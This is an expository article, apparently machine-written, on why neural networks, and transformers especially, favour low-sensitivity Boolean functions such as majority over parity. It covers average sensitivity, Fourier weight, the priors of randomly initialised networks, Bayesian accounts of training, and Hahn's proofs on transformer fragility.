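# Which Boolean functions neural networks learn: the bias toward simple, low-sensitivity functions and what it implies for logic circuits in trained models

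## Boolean functions and how their simplicity is measured

A Boolean function assigns an output of 0 or 1 to every string of n input bits. The logic gates in a computer chip compute Boolean functions, and so does any procedure that answers a yes-or-no question about a list of yes-or-no facts. Researchers test neural networks on these functions because each one has an exact definition and, when the inputs are short, they can check a network's answer on every possible string. Much of this work suggests that neural networks, especially transformers, are biased toward computing and learning functions whose output seldom changes when a single input bit flips.

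Majority outputs 1 when more than half of its n input bits are ones, and parity indicates whether the number of ones is even or odd. A short program can compute either function by counting the ones, then comparing the count with n/2 for majority or taking its remainder on division by two for parity. Yet transformers learn majority easily and struggle with parity. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, trained transformers on strings of 100 bits. Every model learned majority perfectly, but they failed to learn parity. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, found that at 40 bits transformers struggled with parity even on the training strings, while LSTMs, an older kind of network, learned it easily. The two functions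 differ in sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the output, but their programs are about equally long, so program length can't explain why transformers find parity harder.

### The functions

Every Boolean function has a truth table, which lists its output for each input string. For a function on n bits, the table has 2ⁿ rows. Each row's output can be 0 or 1 independently of the others, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different functions: 16 on two bits, 256 on three, and over four billion on five. On 40 bits, the table has about 1.1 trillion rows, and nearly all 40-bit functions have no description much shorter than their table.

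A few functions recur throughout the literature. AND gives 1 only when all its inputs are 1, and OR gives 1 when at least one input is 1. XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 when its two input bits differ. Its extension to n bits, the parity function, gives 1 when the number of ones is odd. Some papers use an even count instead, which doesn't change the function's sensitivity. Majority gives 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, and ties, which can occur when the number of inputs is even, usually give 0.

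FIRST copies the first input bit and ignores the rest. It is the extreme case of a sparse function, or junta, which depends on only k of its n input bits, with k much smaller than n. Parity also has sparse versions, such as the parity of four particular bits in a 40-bit string. A learner given whole strings and their answers must then find which of the 91,390 possible sets of four positions determines the answer, a search that full parity does not require.

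### Sensitivity

Take a function f and an input string x, and write $x^{\oplus i}$ for the string x with its i-th bit flipped. The sensitivity of f at x is the number of single-bit flips that change the output:

$$s(f,x)=\#\{\,i : f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\}$$

The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings,

$$s(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} s(f,x),$$

and it runs from 0, for a function that always gives the same output, up to n. Division by n gives the normalised average sensitivity, $\mathcal{S}(f)=s(f)/n$, which Bhattamishra and colleagues use to compare strings of different lengths. It has a direct reading. Draw a string at random and flip one of its bits at random; $\mathcal{S}(f)$ is the probability that the output changes.

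Mathematicians also call the average sensitivity s(f) the total influence. The influence of a bit is the probability that flipping it changes the output for a random string. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that the influences of the n bits add up to s(f).

Three-bit functions are small enough to work out by hand. Grouping the eight strings by their number of ones is enough, because each of the four functions below has the same sensitivity at every string in a group.

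| Function | no ones (1 string) | one 1 (3 strings) | two 1s (3 strings) | three 1s (1 string) | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.75 |
| FIRST | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 1.5 |
| XOR | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 24 | 3 |

AND has sensitivity 3 at 111, because the output is 1 and flipping any of the three bits turns it to 0. At 110 the output is 0 and only flipping the last bit changes it, so the sensitivity is 1. At 100 no single flip changes the output, so the sensitivity is 0. Majority has sensitivity 0 at 111, because at least two 1s remain after any single flip, and sensitivity 2 at 110, because flipping either of the two 1s changes the output. OR behaves like AND with 0 and 1 exchanged, so it has the same average sensitivity as AND.

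At three bits these numbers lie close together. At 40 they do not.

| Function of 40 bits | Average sensitivity | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 40 | 1 |
| A random truth table | about 20 | about 0.5 |
| Majority | 5.01 | 0.125 |
| Parity of four chosen bits | 4 | 0.1 |
| FIRST | 1 | 0.025 |
| AND | about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 2 × 10⁻¹² |

A random truth table provides the baseline. If a coin toss fills each row, each of the 40 possible bit flips has an even chance of changing the output, so the expected average sensitivity is 20. Because the average runs over a trillion strings, its standard deviation is only $\sqrt{n/2^{n+1}}$, or about four millionths at n = 40. An enormous number of functions have an average sensitivity of 5, but picking truth tables at random would virtually never produce one, so a procedure that regularly finds such functions has a bias.

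Majority's average sensitivity comes from strings at the edge of a tie. About 12.5% of all 40-bit strings have exactly 20 ones, and flipping any of the 20 zeros changes the output. Another 11.9% have 21 ones, and flipping any of those ones changes it (per-string counts from Kövér and colleagues). For the remaining three quarters of the strings, no single flip changes the output. For large n, the average is close to $\sqrt{2/\pi}\cdot\sqrt{n}$, an estimate from Bun's (2022) lecture notes, *Central Limit Theorem and Majority*, which gives 5.05 here against the exact 5.01. The average therefore grows with length, but its normalised value shrinks, to about 0.008 at 10,000 bits, while parity's normalised value is 1 at every length.

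Average sensitivity does not show how sensitivity is distributed across strings. FIRST has a lower average than majority, 1 against 5, but every string has sensitivity exactly 1 under FIRST, while majority has hundreds of billions of strings at which no single flip changes the output. Kövér and colleagues therefore use the whole sensitivity profile, which records how many strings have each sensitivity from 0 to n. Their proofs depend on the number of strings with sensitivity 0.

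Proofs about networks also require a definition of sensitivity for real-valued functions, because a network's raw output is a real number that is later rounded to a bit. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, write bits as −1 and +1 and define the sensitivity at x as a quarter of the sum of the squared changes in output, $\tfrac14\sum_i |f(x)-f(x^{\oplus i})|^2$. For a function with outputs −1 and +1, each change of output contributes 1, so the sensitivity is the number of bits whose flip changes the output. The formula also covers functions such as the mean of the n bits, where each flip moves the output by only 2/n and the average sensitivity is 1/n.

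### The same quantity in terms of parities

The use of −1 and +1 has a second benefit. Let −1 stand for "true" and +1 for "false". The parity of any set S of bits is then simply their product, $\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$, which is −1 when an odd number of them are true. O'Donnell (2021), in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, proves that every function of n bits is a weighted sum of such parities, in exactly one way:

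$$f(x)=\sum_{S}\hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x)$$

This is the Fourier expansion of f, and the numbers $\hat f(S)$ are its Fourier coefficients. Each coefficient is the average of $f(x)\chi_S(x)$ over all strings, so it measures how closely f agrees with the parity $\chi_S$. The degree of f is the size of the largest set S whose coefficient is not zero.

For AND on two bits the expansion is

$$\mathrm{AND}(x_1,x_2)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_1x_2.$$

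When both inputs are true (−1), the sum is ½ − ½ − ½ − ½ = −1, which means "true". The other three input combinations all give +1. The square of each coefficient is ¼, and the four squares add up to 1. By Parseval's theorem, the squared coefficients add up to 1 for every function with outputs −1 and +1. One can therefore treat them as shares of the function and measure how much of it falls on small sets of bits and how much on large ones.

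Average sensitivity answers exactly that question. The identity, in the form that *The Banach-Butterfly Invariant* (2026) gives, is

$$s(f)=\sum_{S}|S|\,\hat f(S)^2,$$

where |S| is the number of bits in S. Two-bit AND has a quarter of its weight on the empty set, a quarter on each single bit and a quarter on the pair, so its average sensitivity is 0 + ¼ + ¼ + 2·¼ = 1. The truth table agrees: the sensitivities at 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 1, 1 and 2.

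The identity can be derived one bit at a time. Flipping bit i reverses the sign of every product that contains bit i and leaves the others alone, so the change in f is twice the part of the sum that involves i. By Parseval's theorem, the mean square of that change is four times the sum of $\hat f(S)^2$ over the sets containing i. The change is ±2 when the output flips and 0 otherwise, so its mean square is also four times the probability of a flip. That probability is the influence of bit i, which therefore equals the total weight on sets that contain i. Adding over all bits counts each set S once for every bit in it, which produces the factor |S|.

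Three-bit majority has coefficients of ½ on each of the three single bits and −½ on the product of all three, so its average sensitivity is (1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1.5, as in the first table. Parity on n bits has all its weight on one set of size n. A bias toward low average sensitivity is therefore a bias toward functions made mostly of small parities, so Hahn and Rofin treat the reported preferences of transformers for low sensitivity and for low degree as two aspects of one phenomenon.

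### Where measures of simplicity disagree

"Simple" has several exact definitions, and they rank functions differently. One is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a function's truth table. Bhattamishra and colleagues observe that low sensitivity implies low Kolmogorov complexity, but that the converse can fail. Parity is the clearest counterexample, since it has nearly the lowest possible Kolmogorov complexity and the highest possible sensitivity.

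The first half holds for the maximum sensitivity over all strings, but a function can have low average sensitivity and still need a long description. If a function's sensitivity never exceeds k, its values on the strings within 2k flips of any one string determine the rest. For small k, those strings are a small part of the table. Now suppose a function of 40 bits gives 1 on one string in a thousand, chosen without any pattern, and 0 on the rest. Its average sensitivity is only about 0.08, less than a tenth of FIRST's, but a full description would still have to list about a billion strings.

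Degree also disagrees with average sensitivity in the other direction, since it can be high when average sensitivity is low. The AND of 40 bits has degree 40, the same as parity, because its coefficient on the full set of bits is not zero. But the size of that coefficient is only 2⁻³⁹, and nearly all the weight lies on the constant term. Degree depends only on the largest set with a nonzero coefficient, so it doesn't distinguish the 40-bit parity from a function with a tiny parity component. Average sensitivity does, because it weights the size of each set by its squared coefficient.

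The size of a logical formula ranks functions in yet another order. Suppose the formula must be an OR of ANDs, where each AND, or term, may use bits or their negations. AND of 40 bits then needs one term, and parity needs 2³⁹, about 550 billion, the most that any function can need. Sensitivity ranks these two functions the same way. But majority needs one term for each set of 21 bits, or about 131 billion, which puts it close to parity. Formula size would therefore be a poor guide to which functions are hard for transformers to learn. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that formula size and sensitivity correlate across randomly drawn networks on seven-bit strings, but a correlation within such a sample is weak evidence of how the two measures rank a particular function.

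A function can also have low sensitivity because it nearly always gives the same output. If f gives 1 on a fraction p of the strings, every single-bit flip that changes the output starts or ends at one of those strings, so the average sensitivity is at most 2np. For p = 0.001 and n = 40 this bound is 0.08, and the patternless scatter described above nearly reaches it. AND also has low average sensitivity for this reason. Functions that give 0 and 1 equally often have an average sensitivity of at least 1, because their coefficient on the empty set is zero, so all their weight sits on sets of one bit or more and the sum in the identity is at least 1. FIRST reaches this minimum. If a batch of networks has an average sensitivity far below 1, the first thing to check is therefore whether their outputs vary much with the input.

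### The effect of the encoding

Sensitivity is defined for functions on bit strings, so it can depend on how a question's input is encoded. For example, whether a binary number is odd depends only on its last digit, so the function copies one bit and has average sensitivity 1 however long the number is. If the number is instead given as a row of n cells, each marked or blank, and equals the number of marks, the function is the parity of n bits, which has sensitivity n on every input.

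Re-encoding the input can make even parity a low-sensitivity function. Suppose we replace a string of bits with its running parities, so that the i-th new bit is the parity of the first i old bits. The new string carries the same information, and its last bit is the parity of the whole old string. But recovering a single old bit from the middle of the string now requires the XOR of two neighbouring new bits, so a function that returns that bit has sensitivity 2 instead of 1. Kövér and colleagues correctly remark that a binary code can always stand in for a larger alphabet, but the resulting sensitivities depend on which code is used.

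Average sensitivity also depends on how the inputs are distributed. The averages above give every string equal weight. If each of the 40 bits were 1 with probability 0.9, a typical string would have about 36 ones, so majority would almost never be near a tie and its average sensitivity would be close to 0. Parity's would still be 40, because flipping any bit changes its output.

### Networks, and three separate claims about them

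A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In a feedforward network, the input passes through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. An LSTM reads its input one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. This design suits parity, which it can compute by remembering one bit and flipping it at every 1. A transformer processes all positions of the string together. In each layer, a step called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from all the positions, with weights that depend on the contents of those positions. A small feedforward network then processes the result.

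Gradient training starts from random weights. It measures the error on a set of example strings with known answers, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The network has learned the function if it also gives the right answers on strings outside the examples.

For strings of a fixed length, most kinds of network can compute parity with some setting of the weights, so "Transformers are bad at parity" is false there if it is a claim about expressivity, meaning that no setting of the weights works. A feedforward network can compute the parity of forty inputs with forty hidden units. Unit k fires when at least k of the inputs are ones, and the output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones, which gives 1 when the count of ones is odd and 0 when it is even. For transformers, Hahn and Rofin point to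 a construction that David Chiang and Peter Cholak published in 2022, which relies on layer normalisation, a step that rescales the vector of numbers at each position to a standard size. The existing impossibility proofs concern one fixed set of weights that has to work on strings of every length, under particular assumptions about the architecture.

The claim could instead be about random weights. A network with randomly drawn weights computes some Boolean function before it has seen any data. Repeating the draw many times gives a probability for each function, and these probabilities form the network's prior over functions. If every truth table were equally likely, the average sensitivity on 40 bits would almost always be very close to 20. We can use sampling to measure how far the actual prior departs from this uniform case, and for transformers on long strings we can partly prove it.

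Users of these systems care about learnability, meaning whether training finds weights that compute the function. Learnability depends on the examples and the training method as well as the architecture, so it can't be inferred simply from whether the architecture can express the function or how often random weights compute it. A transformer can express parity, for example, but training does not find it at these lengths. Kövér and colleagues prove that almost every random setting of a transformer's weights fails to compute FIRST once the strings are long enough, yet all the transformers they trained on FIRST at 100 bits learned it perfectly. The proof concerns the limit of long strings, and 100 bits may be well short of the length at which it applies, so the two results are consistent. But claims about trained weights still need evidence beyond results about random ones. Bhattamishra and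 colleagues similarly say that the low-sensitivity bias does not explain why their transformers did well on sparse parities, though the two could be related.

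## What randomly initialised networks compute

Researchers measure a network's prior over functions by recording the full truth table of each randomly drawn network. They then compare how often each table appears with how often it would appear in a uniform draw, in which all tables are equally likely. This is practical only for short input strings. With seven-bit inputs, a table has 128 rows, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible tables, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. For much longer strings, researchers estimate the function's sensitivity on a sample of strings instead of identifying the function.

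### Seven-bit functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a feedforward network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each, and one output. A ReLU is a unit that replaces negative values with zero. They checked that the network can express almost all seven-bit functions, then sampled up to ten billion settings of its weights.

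Under a uniform draw, the chance of seeing any table twice in ten billion tries is about 10⁻¹⁹. The random networks produced some tables over and over. When Valle Pérez and his co-authors ranked the functions by frequency, the function at rank r had a probability close to

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\,\ln N},\qquad N=2^{128},$$

a formula with nothing left to adjust. It gives the commonest function about 1% of all draws and the rarest about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, a range of some 39 orders of magnitude. The sample itself can cover only about ten of these, and the rest is extrapolation. Normal and uniform weight distributions of several widths gave nearly the same curve.

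The frequent functions all had truth tables that compress well. Their probability also correlated with two measures based on bit flips. One is the normalised average sensitivity plus the same quantity for pairs of flips, and the other is the share of strings with sensitivity of at least 1. This is direct evidence of a low-sensitivity bias in a small feedforward network. But the complexity measures correlate with one another, so one cannot tell from the sample which of them the probability follows most closely.

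An argument from information theory explains part of the pattern. Someone who knows the network's layout and the sampling rule could work out every function's probability and assign short code words to the common functions. A function with probability P then needs a code word of about log₂(1/P) bits, or ten bits for a function that comes up once in a thousand draws. The code word and a fixed description of the network together describe the function completely, so a function with no short description can't be common. As Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that a network has any bias, only that a strong bias would have to favour functions with short descriptions. The bound also allows functions with short descriptions to be rare, which matters for parity.

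### Lopsided truth tables

The bias has an exact form for a perceptron, which multiplies each input bit by a weight, adds the products and outputs 1 when the sum is above zero. Let t be the number of n-bit inputs on which it outputs 1. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that a random perceptron gives each t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ. By contrast, drawing a seven-bit truth table uniformly at random nearly always gives a t between 47 and 81.

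The theorem requires that reversing the sign of any weight leaves the weight distribution unchanged, which is true of the usual distributions. One can then draw the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards, with all 2ⁿ sign patterns equally likely. The theorem follows if, for fixed sizes, every sign pattern gives a different t.

Let A be the sum of the absolute values of the negative weights. Swapping 0 and 1 in the input bits that have negative weights reorders the rows of the truth table but doesn't change t. The perceptron then outputs 1 exactly when the absolute values of the weights on the bits equal to 1 add up to more than A. Each of the 2ⁿ input strings gives one such sum, and A is one of these sums, so t is the number of sums larger than A. With continuous weights no two sums are equal, so each sign pattern gives A a different rank among them, and t takes every value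 from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 once across the sign patterns.

For example, weights of sizes 1 and 2 give the sums 0, 1, 2 and 3. If both weights are positive, A is 0 and t is 3. If only the first is negative, t is 2. If only the second is negative, t is 1, and if both are negative, t is 0.

This makes lopsided tables far more likely than they would be in a uniform draw. Only one table has t = 0, so at seven bits the constant function 0 has probability 1/128, against 3 × 10⁻³⁹ in a uniform draw. Seven of the functions that a perceptron can express have t = 1, and they share another 1/128. The millions of functions with t near 64 also share only 1/128 for each value of t.

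Lopsidedness alone lowers sensitivity only moderately. If a table has a share p of ones and no other pattern, flipping an input bit changes the output with probability 2p(1 − p). The average over all p from 0 to 1 is one third, compared with one half for a uniform draw. But Mingard and colleagues also found a bias among functions with the same t. At t = 64, where the table is balanced, the seven most probable functions each copied one of the seven input bits. These functions, FIRST and its equivalents, are the least sensitive of all balanced functions.

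A perceptron can't compute many sensitive functions, including the XOR of two bits. Networks with a wide enough hidden layer can express every function, but they showed a stronger bias toward truth tables that are mostly zeros or mostly ones. Mingard and his co-authors proved that, for infinitely wide ReLU networks without thresholds, adding a layer never raises the average entropy of the table (its balance between zeros and ones) and usually lowers it. In their simulations with seven inputs and 64 units per layer, nearly all the probability shifted to the two constant functions as depth increased. Large random thresholds had the same effect. Constant functions have low sensitivity because they ignore their input, but this kind of low sensitivity hardly helps a network learn.

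The bias toward lopsided truth tables also depends on how the inputs are encoded. When the inputs are −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, a perceptron without a threshold gives opposite outputs for strings that differ in every bit, so exactly half its truth table is ones and the bias disappears. The bias returns when the network has hidden layers.

### The distance to a different answer

*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) studies how many input bits one must flip to change a random network's answer. For ReLU networks with very wide hidden layers and inputs of −1 and +1, the raw outputs on two input strings follow a joint normal distribution. Their correlation depends only on how many bits differ, and is at least 1 − 2h/n when h of the n bits differ.

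Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. Setting h = 1, flipping one bit therefore changes the answer with probability at most arccos(1 − 2/n)/π. Multiplying this by n gives an upper bound on the expected average sensitivity.

| Input bits | Uniform draw | Random wide ReLU network, at most | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
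| 40 | 20 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 784 | 392 | 17.8 | 22.3 |

The upper bound on average sensitivity grows like 0.64√n, compared with 0.80√n for majority and n/2 for a uniformly random Boolean function. A typical random ReLU network is therefore about as sensitive as majority, or less. The bound holds at every depth, but the sensitivity of very deep networks can be far below it because their outputs hardly vary.

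De Palma and his co-authors proved that, in a randomly initialised network, the nearest string with a different output is on average at least $\sqrt{n/(2\pi\ln n)}$ bit flips away from a given n-bit string. They also proved that if one flips bits in random order, the average number of flips needed to change the output grows in proportion to n. In simulations it was about n/3. For a Boolean function drawn uniformly at random, the corresponding averages are one flip and two flips.

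Their rough calculation shows where the two rates come from. If the raw output has typical size 1, flipping one bit moves it by a random amount of typical size 2/√n. Random flips partly cancel, so h of them move the output by about 2√(h/n), which reaches 1 after n/4 flips. Choosing the most effective of n candidate flips moves the output about √(2 ln n) times as far as a typical flip, and these movements add up without cancelling. The output then changes sign after roughly $\sqrt{n/(8\ln n)}$ flips, close to the exact result.

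For strings of 784 bits, the first theorem gives about 4.3 flips to reach a different answer. The effect is weaker on short strings. In an exhaustive search, 45% of the tested 50-bit strings had a different answer one flip away, as did 29% of the 150-bit strings.

Parity's output changes whenever any single input bit flips, and De Palma and colleagues conclude that the probability of a random ReLU network computing it is exponentially small in n. Sensitivity therefore predicts parity's frequency in these networks better than program length does, because parity has a short program and could have been common under the coding argument.

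The bias also appears in spiking networks, where each unit accumulates input over several time steps and emits a pulse when the total passes a threshold. *Random spiking neural networks are stable and spectrally simple* (Araya, Datres and Kutyniok, 2025) proved that, for random weights and long inputs, flipping up to order √n of the bits very probably leaves the network's output unchanged. For a single spiking unit that receives the same string at every step, the probability that the output changes is at most a constant times $t^2\sqrt{h/n}$, where t is here the number of time steps and h the number of flipped bits. One flip therefore changes the output with probability at most of order 1/√n, the same rate as in a wide ReLU network, although the bound weakens quickly as t grows. The paper also shows that the functions put most of their Fourier weight on small sets of bits. Araya and colleagues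 describe this as a weaker form of simplicity than De Palma's, since it concerns averages over strings and doesn't guarantee that the nearest string with a different output is far away.

### Activation function, weight scale and depth

All these feedforward results depend on how a layer treats two nearly identical inputs. In a wide network, each layer turns the correlation ρ between the values for two strings into a new correlation. When the gap 1 − ρ is small, the layer multiplies it by a roughly constant factor. If the factor is below 1, the network is in what researchers call the ordered regime, where the gap shrinks from layer to layer and different strings end up with the same answer. A factor above 1 puts it in the chaotic regime. The gap then grows until strings that differed in a single bit have largely unrelated answers, and the truth table begins to look random.

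For plain ReLU networks the factor is exactly 1 without thresholds and lower with them. Changing the weight scale can't raise it above 1, because multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. In networks that use tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1, large weights do raise the factor above 1. Two 40-bit strings that differ in one bit start with a gap of 0.05. If the factor were 1.5, twelve layers would multiply a small gap by about 130, far more than enough to make the outputs unrelated.

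De Palma and his co-authors note that with tanh units, the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different answer still grows like $\sqrt{n/\ln n}$, but the constant in front can be exponentially small in the number of layers, so the bias may be absent at any realistic input length. In 2019 Greg Yang and Hadi Salman reported networks whose prior over functions looked uniform. Mingard and colleagues traced this to settings deep in the chaotic regime and thought it could happen with tanh but most likely not with ReLU. The claim that random networks favour simple functions is therefore well supported for wide ReLU networks, but for tanh networks it holds only when the weights are small enough for the depth.

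### Random transformers and LSTMs

The theorems above do not cover transformers, and the evidence for transformers in this section comes from sampling. Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled random transformers and LSTMs of various depths and widths, with between 75 and 1,000 networks for each configuration. They tested strings of 5 to 200 bits, but most of the reported results are for 20 bits. For strings longer than ten bits, they estimated each network's sensitivity from 10,000 random strings.

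They drew the weights in four ways. Two used large weights, either uniform between −10 and 10 or normal with a standard deviation of 10. The other two were the uniform and normal versions of Xavier initialisation, a common way to set weights before training, which gives wider networks smaller weights. At a width of 256, for example, the normal version has a standard deviation of 1/16.

With large weights, most transformers had very low sensitivity, while the LSTMs were spread over much higher values, though still below the normalised sensitivity of one half expected of a uniformly random Boolean function. Under Xavier initialisation both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower. Because training normally starts from small weights, this smaller gap weakens the case that the prior explains differences between trained transformers and trained LSTMs. The LSTM results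 also resemble those for tanh networks, as one might expect, since LSTMs contain tanh units.

With uniformly distributed weights, adding layers made high sensitivity more likely in both transformers and LSTMs, whereas adding ReLU layers to a feedforward network lowers the entropy of the functions it computes. But 12-layer transformers were still far less sensitive than one-layer LSTMs. The normalised sensitivity of transformers fell as the networks became wider or the strings longer, while that of LSTMs stayed high even for 200-bit strings. Bhattamishra and his co-authors do not claim to know why transformers are less sensitive, but they noticed that attention in the random transformers behaved much like hard attention, which takes information from a single position instead of averaging over many. Transformers restricted to hard attention can compute only functions of low average sensitivity.

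Some of the transformers' low sensitivity may come from nearly constant outputs. In a separate sample on seven-bit strings, sensitivity correlated with the entropy of the truth table, as expected if nearly constant functions account for some of the effect. At 20 bits, the method can't always distinguish a constant function from one whose output differs on only a few strings. AND gives 1 on only one of about a million strings, so a sample of 10,000 would usually give it a sensitivity of exactly zero, the same as a constant function.

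When Boolean functions on five-bit strings are drawn uniformly at random, parity comes up less than once in two billion draws. Bhattamishra et al. randomly initialised ten million small LSTMs and found that about one in 30,000 computed parity, over 60,000 times the uniform rate. None of the ten million transformers they initialised computed it.

The LSTM result is strong and fits how easily LSTMs learn parity. The experiment also shows that random transformers compute parity at least a hundred times less often than these LSTMs. It can't show whether they do so less often than chance, because even if they computed parity exactly as often as a uniform draw does, ten million tries would almost certainly find none. Sampling can never establish that a function has probability zero, or that no setting of the weights computes it. This problem gets worse as the strings get longer, and for very long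 ones the argument has to rest on proof, such as Kövér and colleagues' theorem that almost all random transformers fail to compute functions like FIRST.

### From random weights to trained networks

A prior over untrained networks matters for learning only if training respects it. The usual argument imagines a very slow way to train: draw random weights, check the network against the examples, discard it unless it gets every one right, and repeat. For a set of examples S, Bayes' rule gives the probability of ending with the function f,

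$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}\ \text{ if } f \text{ fits every example, and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where P(S) is the total prior probability of the functions that fit. The examples eliminate functions, but they do not change the odds between any two that remain.

Suppose a learner has seen 118 of the 128 rows of a seven-bit truth table. The ten missing rows leave 1,024 functions that fit. Under a uniform prior these are all equally likely, so the learner can do no better than chance on the missing rows. Doing better requires a prior that favours some functions over others.

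A theorem that Valle Pérez and his co-authors use makes the connection quantitative. For this slow sampler and m independently drawn examples, the expected error ε on new strings satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples. P(S) is at least as large as the prior probability of the true function. With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, a true function of prior probability one in a million guarantees an error of at most 20%. At 2⁻¹²⁸, the value under a uniform prior, the bound is 62%, worse than guessing and so no guarantee at all.

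The same formula shows that a rare function need not be hard to learn from data. If parity on 40 bits had a prior probability of e⁻⁴⁰, a thousand examples would bring the sampler's error down to about 5%, but the sampler might need 10¹⁷ draws to find a network that fits them. The Bayesian argument covers which function the sampler ends up with but leaves out the computation needed to find it.

Gradient training doesn't draw networks at random, so experiments are needed to show whether it finds the functions that fit the data in proportions similar to random sampling. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their seven-bit network many times on sets of 118 examples and counted how often it learned each function. The counts agreed closely, with some scatter, with an approximate Bayesian calculation. Two details weaken the result. Ordinary gradient training did not reach zero error on this task,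 so they used Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, and a variant that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong. The agreement also became significantly worse when they assumed a smaller weight scale in the Bayesian calculation. They suspect that gradient training may also add a bias toward flat solutions, where small changes to the weights do little harm.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard et al., 2021), which Bhattamishra and his co-authors rely on, extended the comparison to a range of architectures and datasets and found approximate agreement. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) moved networks between the ordered and chaotic regimes, which changes how strongly their priors favour simple functions. They combined each prior with an estimate of how well functions of different kinds fit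 the data, and accurately predicted which Boolean functions gradient training found. This is better evidence than a correlation at one setting, because if the prior had no influence on training, changing it would make the predictions wrong. However, the experiment covers feedforward-style classifiers of Boolean functions and doesn't establish the same for transformers on long strings.

Other evidence suggests that the effect of the initial weights depends on the training method. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied the scale of the initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5. With basic gradient training, using small steps and batches of 128 images, every network fitted at least 99.5% of its training images. Yet accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0%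 for the smallest scale to 58.6% for the largest, and training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) left this spread essentially unchanged. With the Adam optimiser, the spread was 4.3 percentage points. A well-tuned standard recipe, with larger steps and a penalty on large weights, removed the spread and reached 94.2% accuracy.

Good training recipes erased the effect of initialisation, but this does not necessarily undermine the Bayesian argument, because Das and colleagues tested only the scale of the initial weights. Their main networks also used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer to a standard size, so the weight scale should hardly affect which functions the untrained networks compute. A bias that comes from the architecture could survive even when the scale has no effect. The experiment does show that two networks can fit the same examples almost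 perfectly and still generalise very differently because of how training moved their weights. The simple Bayesian formula has no term for this effect of training.

De Palma and his co-authors tested how much of the random-network behaviour remained after training. They trained 400 ReLU networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, given as strings of 784 black-or-white pixels, and the networks reached 98.8% accuracy on new images. For random strings, which look nothing like digits, the nearest string with a different answer was still about 4.3 bit flips away, as the theory predicts for untrained networks. For correctly classified images, it was more than ten flips away. Training had therefore changed the function where there were data and left this property almost unchanged elsewhere. Training can also override the prior completely. For example, a network that has learned to copy the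 last bit of its input changes its answer whenever that bit is flipped.

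## Proofs that sensitive functions are fragile in transformers

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, gave early proofs on whether any weights let a transformer compute parity on long strings. Two later papers, which Hahn co-authored, contain most of the theory. They address how small a change to such weights ruins the result, and what share of all possible weights computes the function at all.

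### The influence of a single bit

The positions of a transformer exchange information only through the weighted averages of attention. A position gives each of the n positions a score $a_j$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\hat a_j=\frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{a_i}}$$

If all attention scores lie between −A and A, no attention weight exceeds $e^{2A}/n$. Flipping one input bit may greatly change the vector at that bit's position, but the other positions receive this change multiplied by a weight of order 1/n. The flip also alters one of the n scores, which shifts the remaining weights by a similarly small proportion. The feedforward step can then enlarge these differences only by a fixed factor, and the same reasoning applies to the next layer. Hahn concludes that one flip changes the final output by at most C/n, where C depends on the model's parameters but not on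 the string's length. Recurrent networks have no such limit, since one flip reverses the running parity stored in an LSTM however long the string is.

A transformer can still give right answers under this lemma. Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parities, and a transformer that gives them probabilities of 0.5001 and 0.4999 gets both right. But its confidence must approach zero as the strings grow, and Hahn proved that its cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for predicted probabilities, approaches the level of guessing. He also explained that he couldn't prove a limit on accuracy because a proof that transformers with ordinary attention sometimes fail to evaluate logical formulas would also prove that two classes of circuits are different, which computer scientists believe but have never been able to prove.

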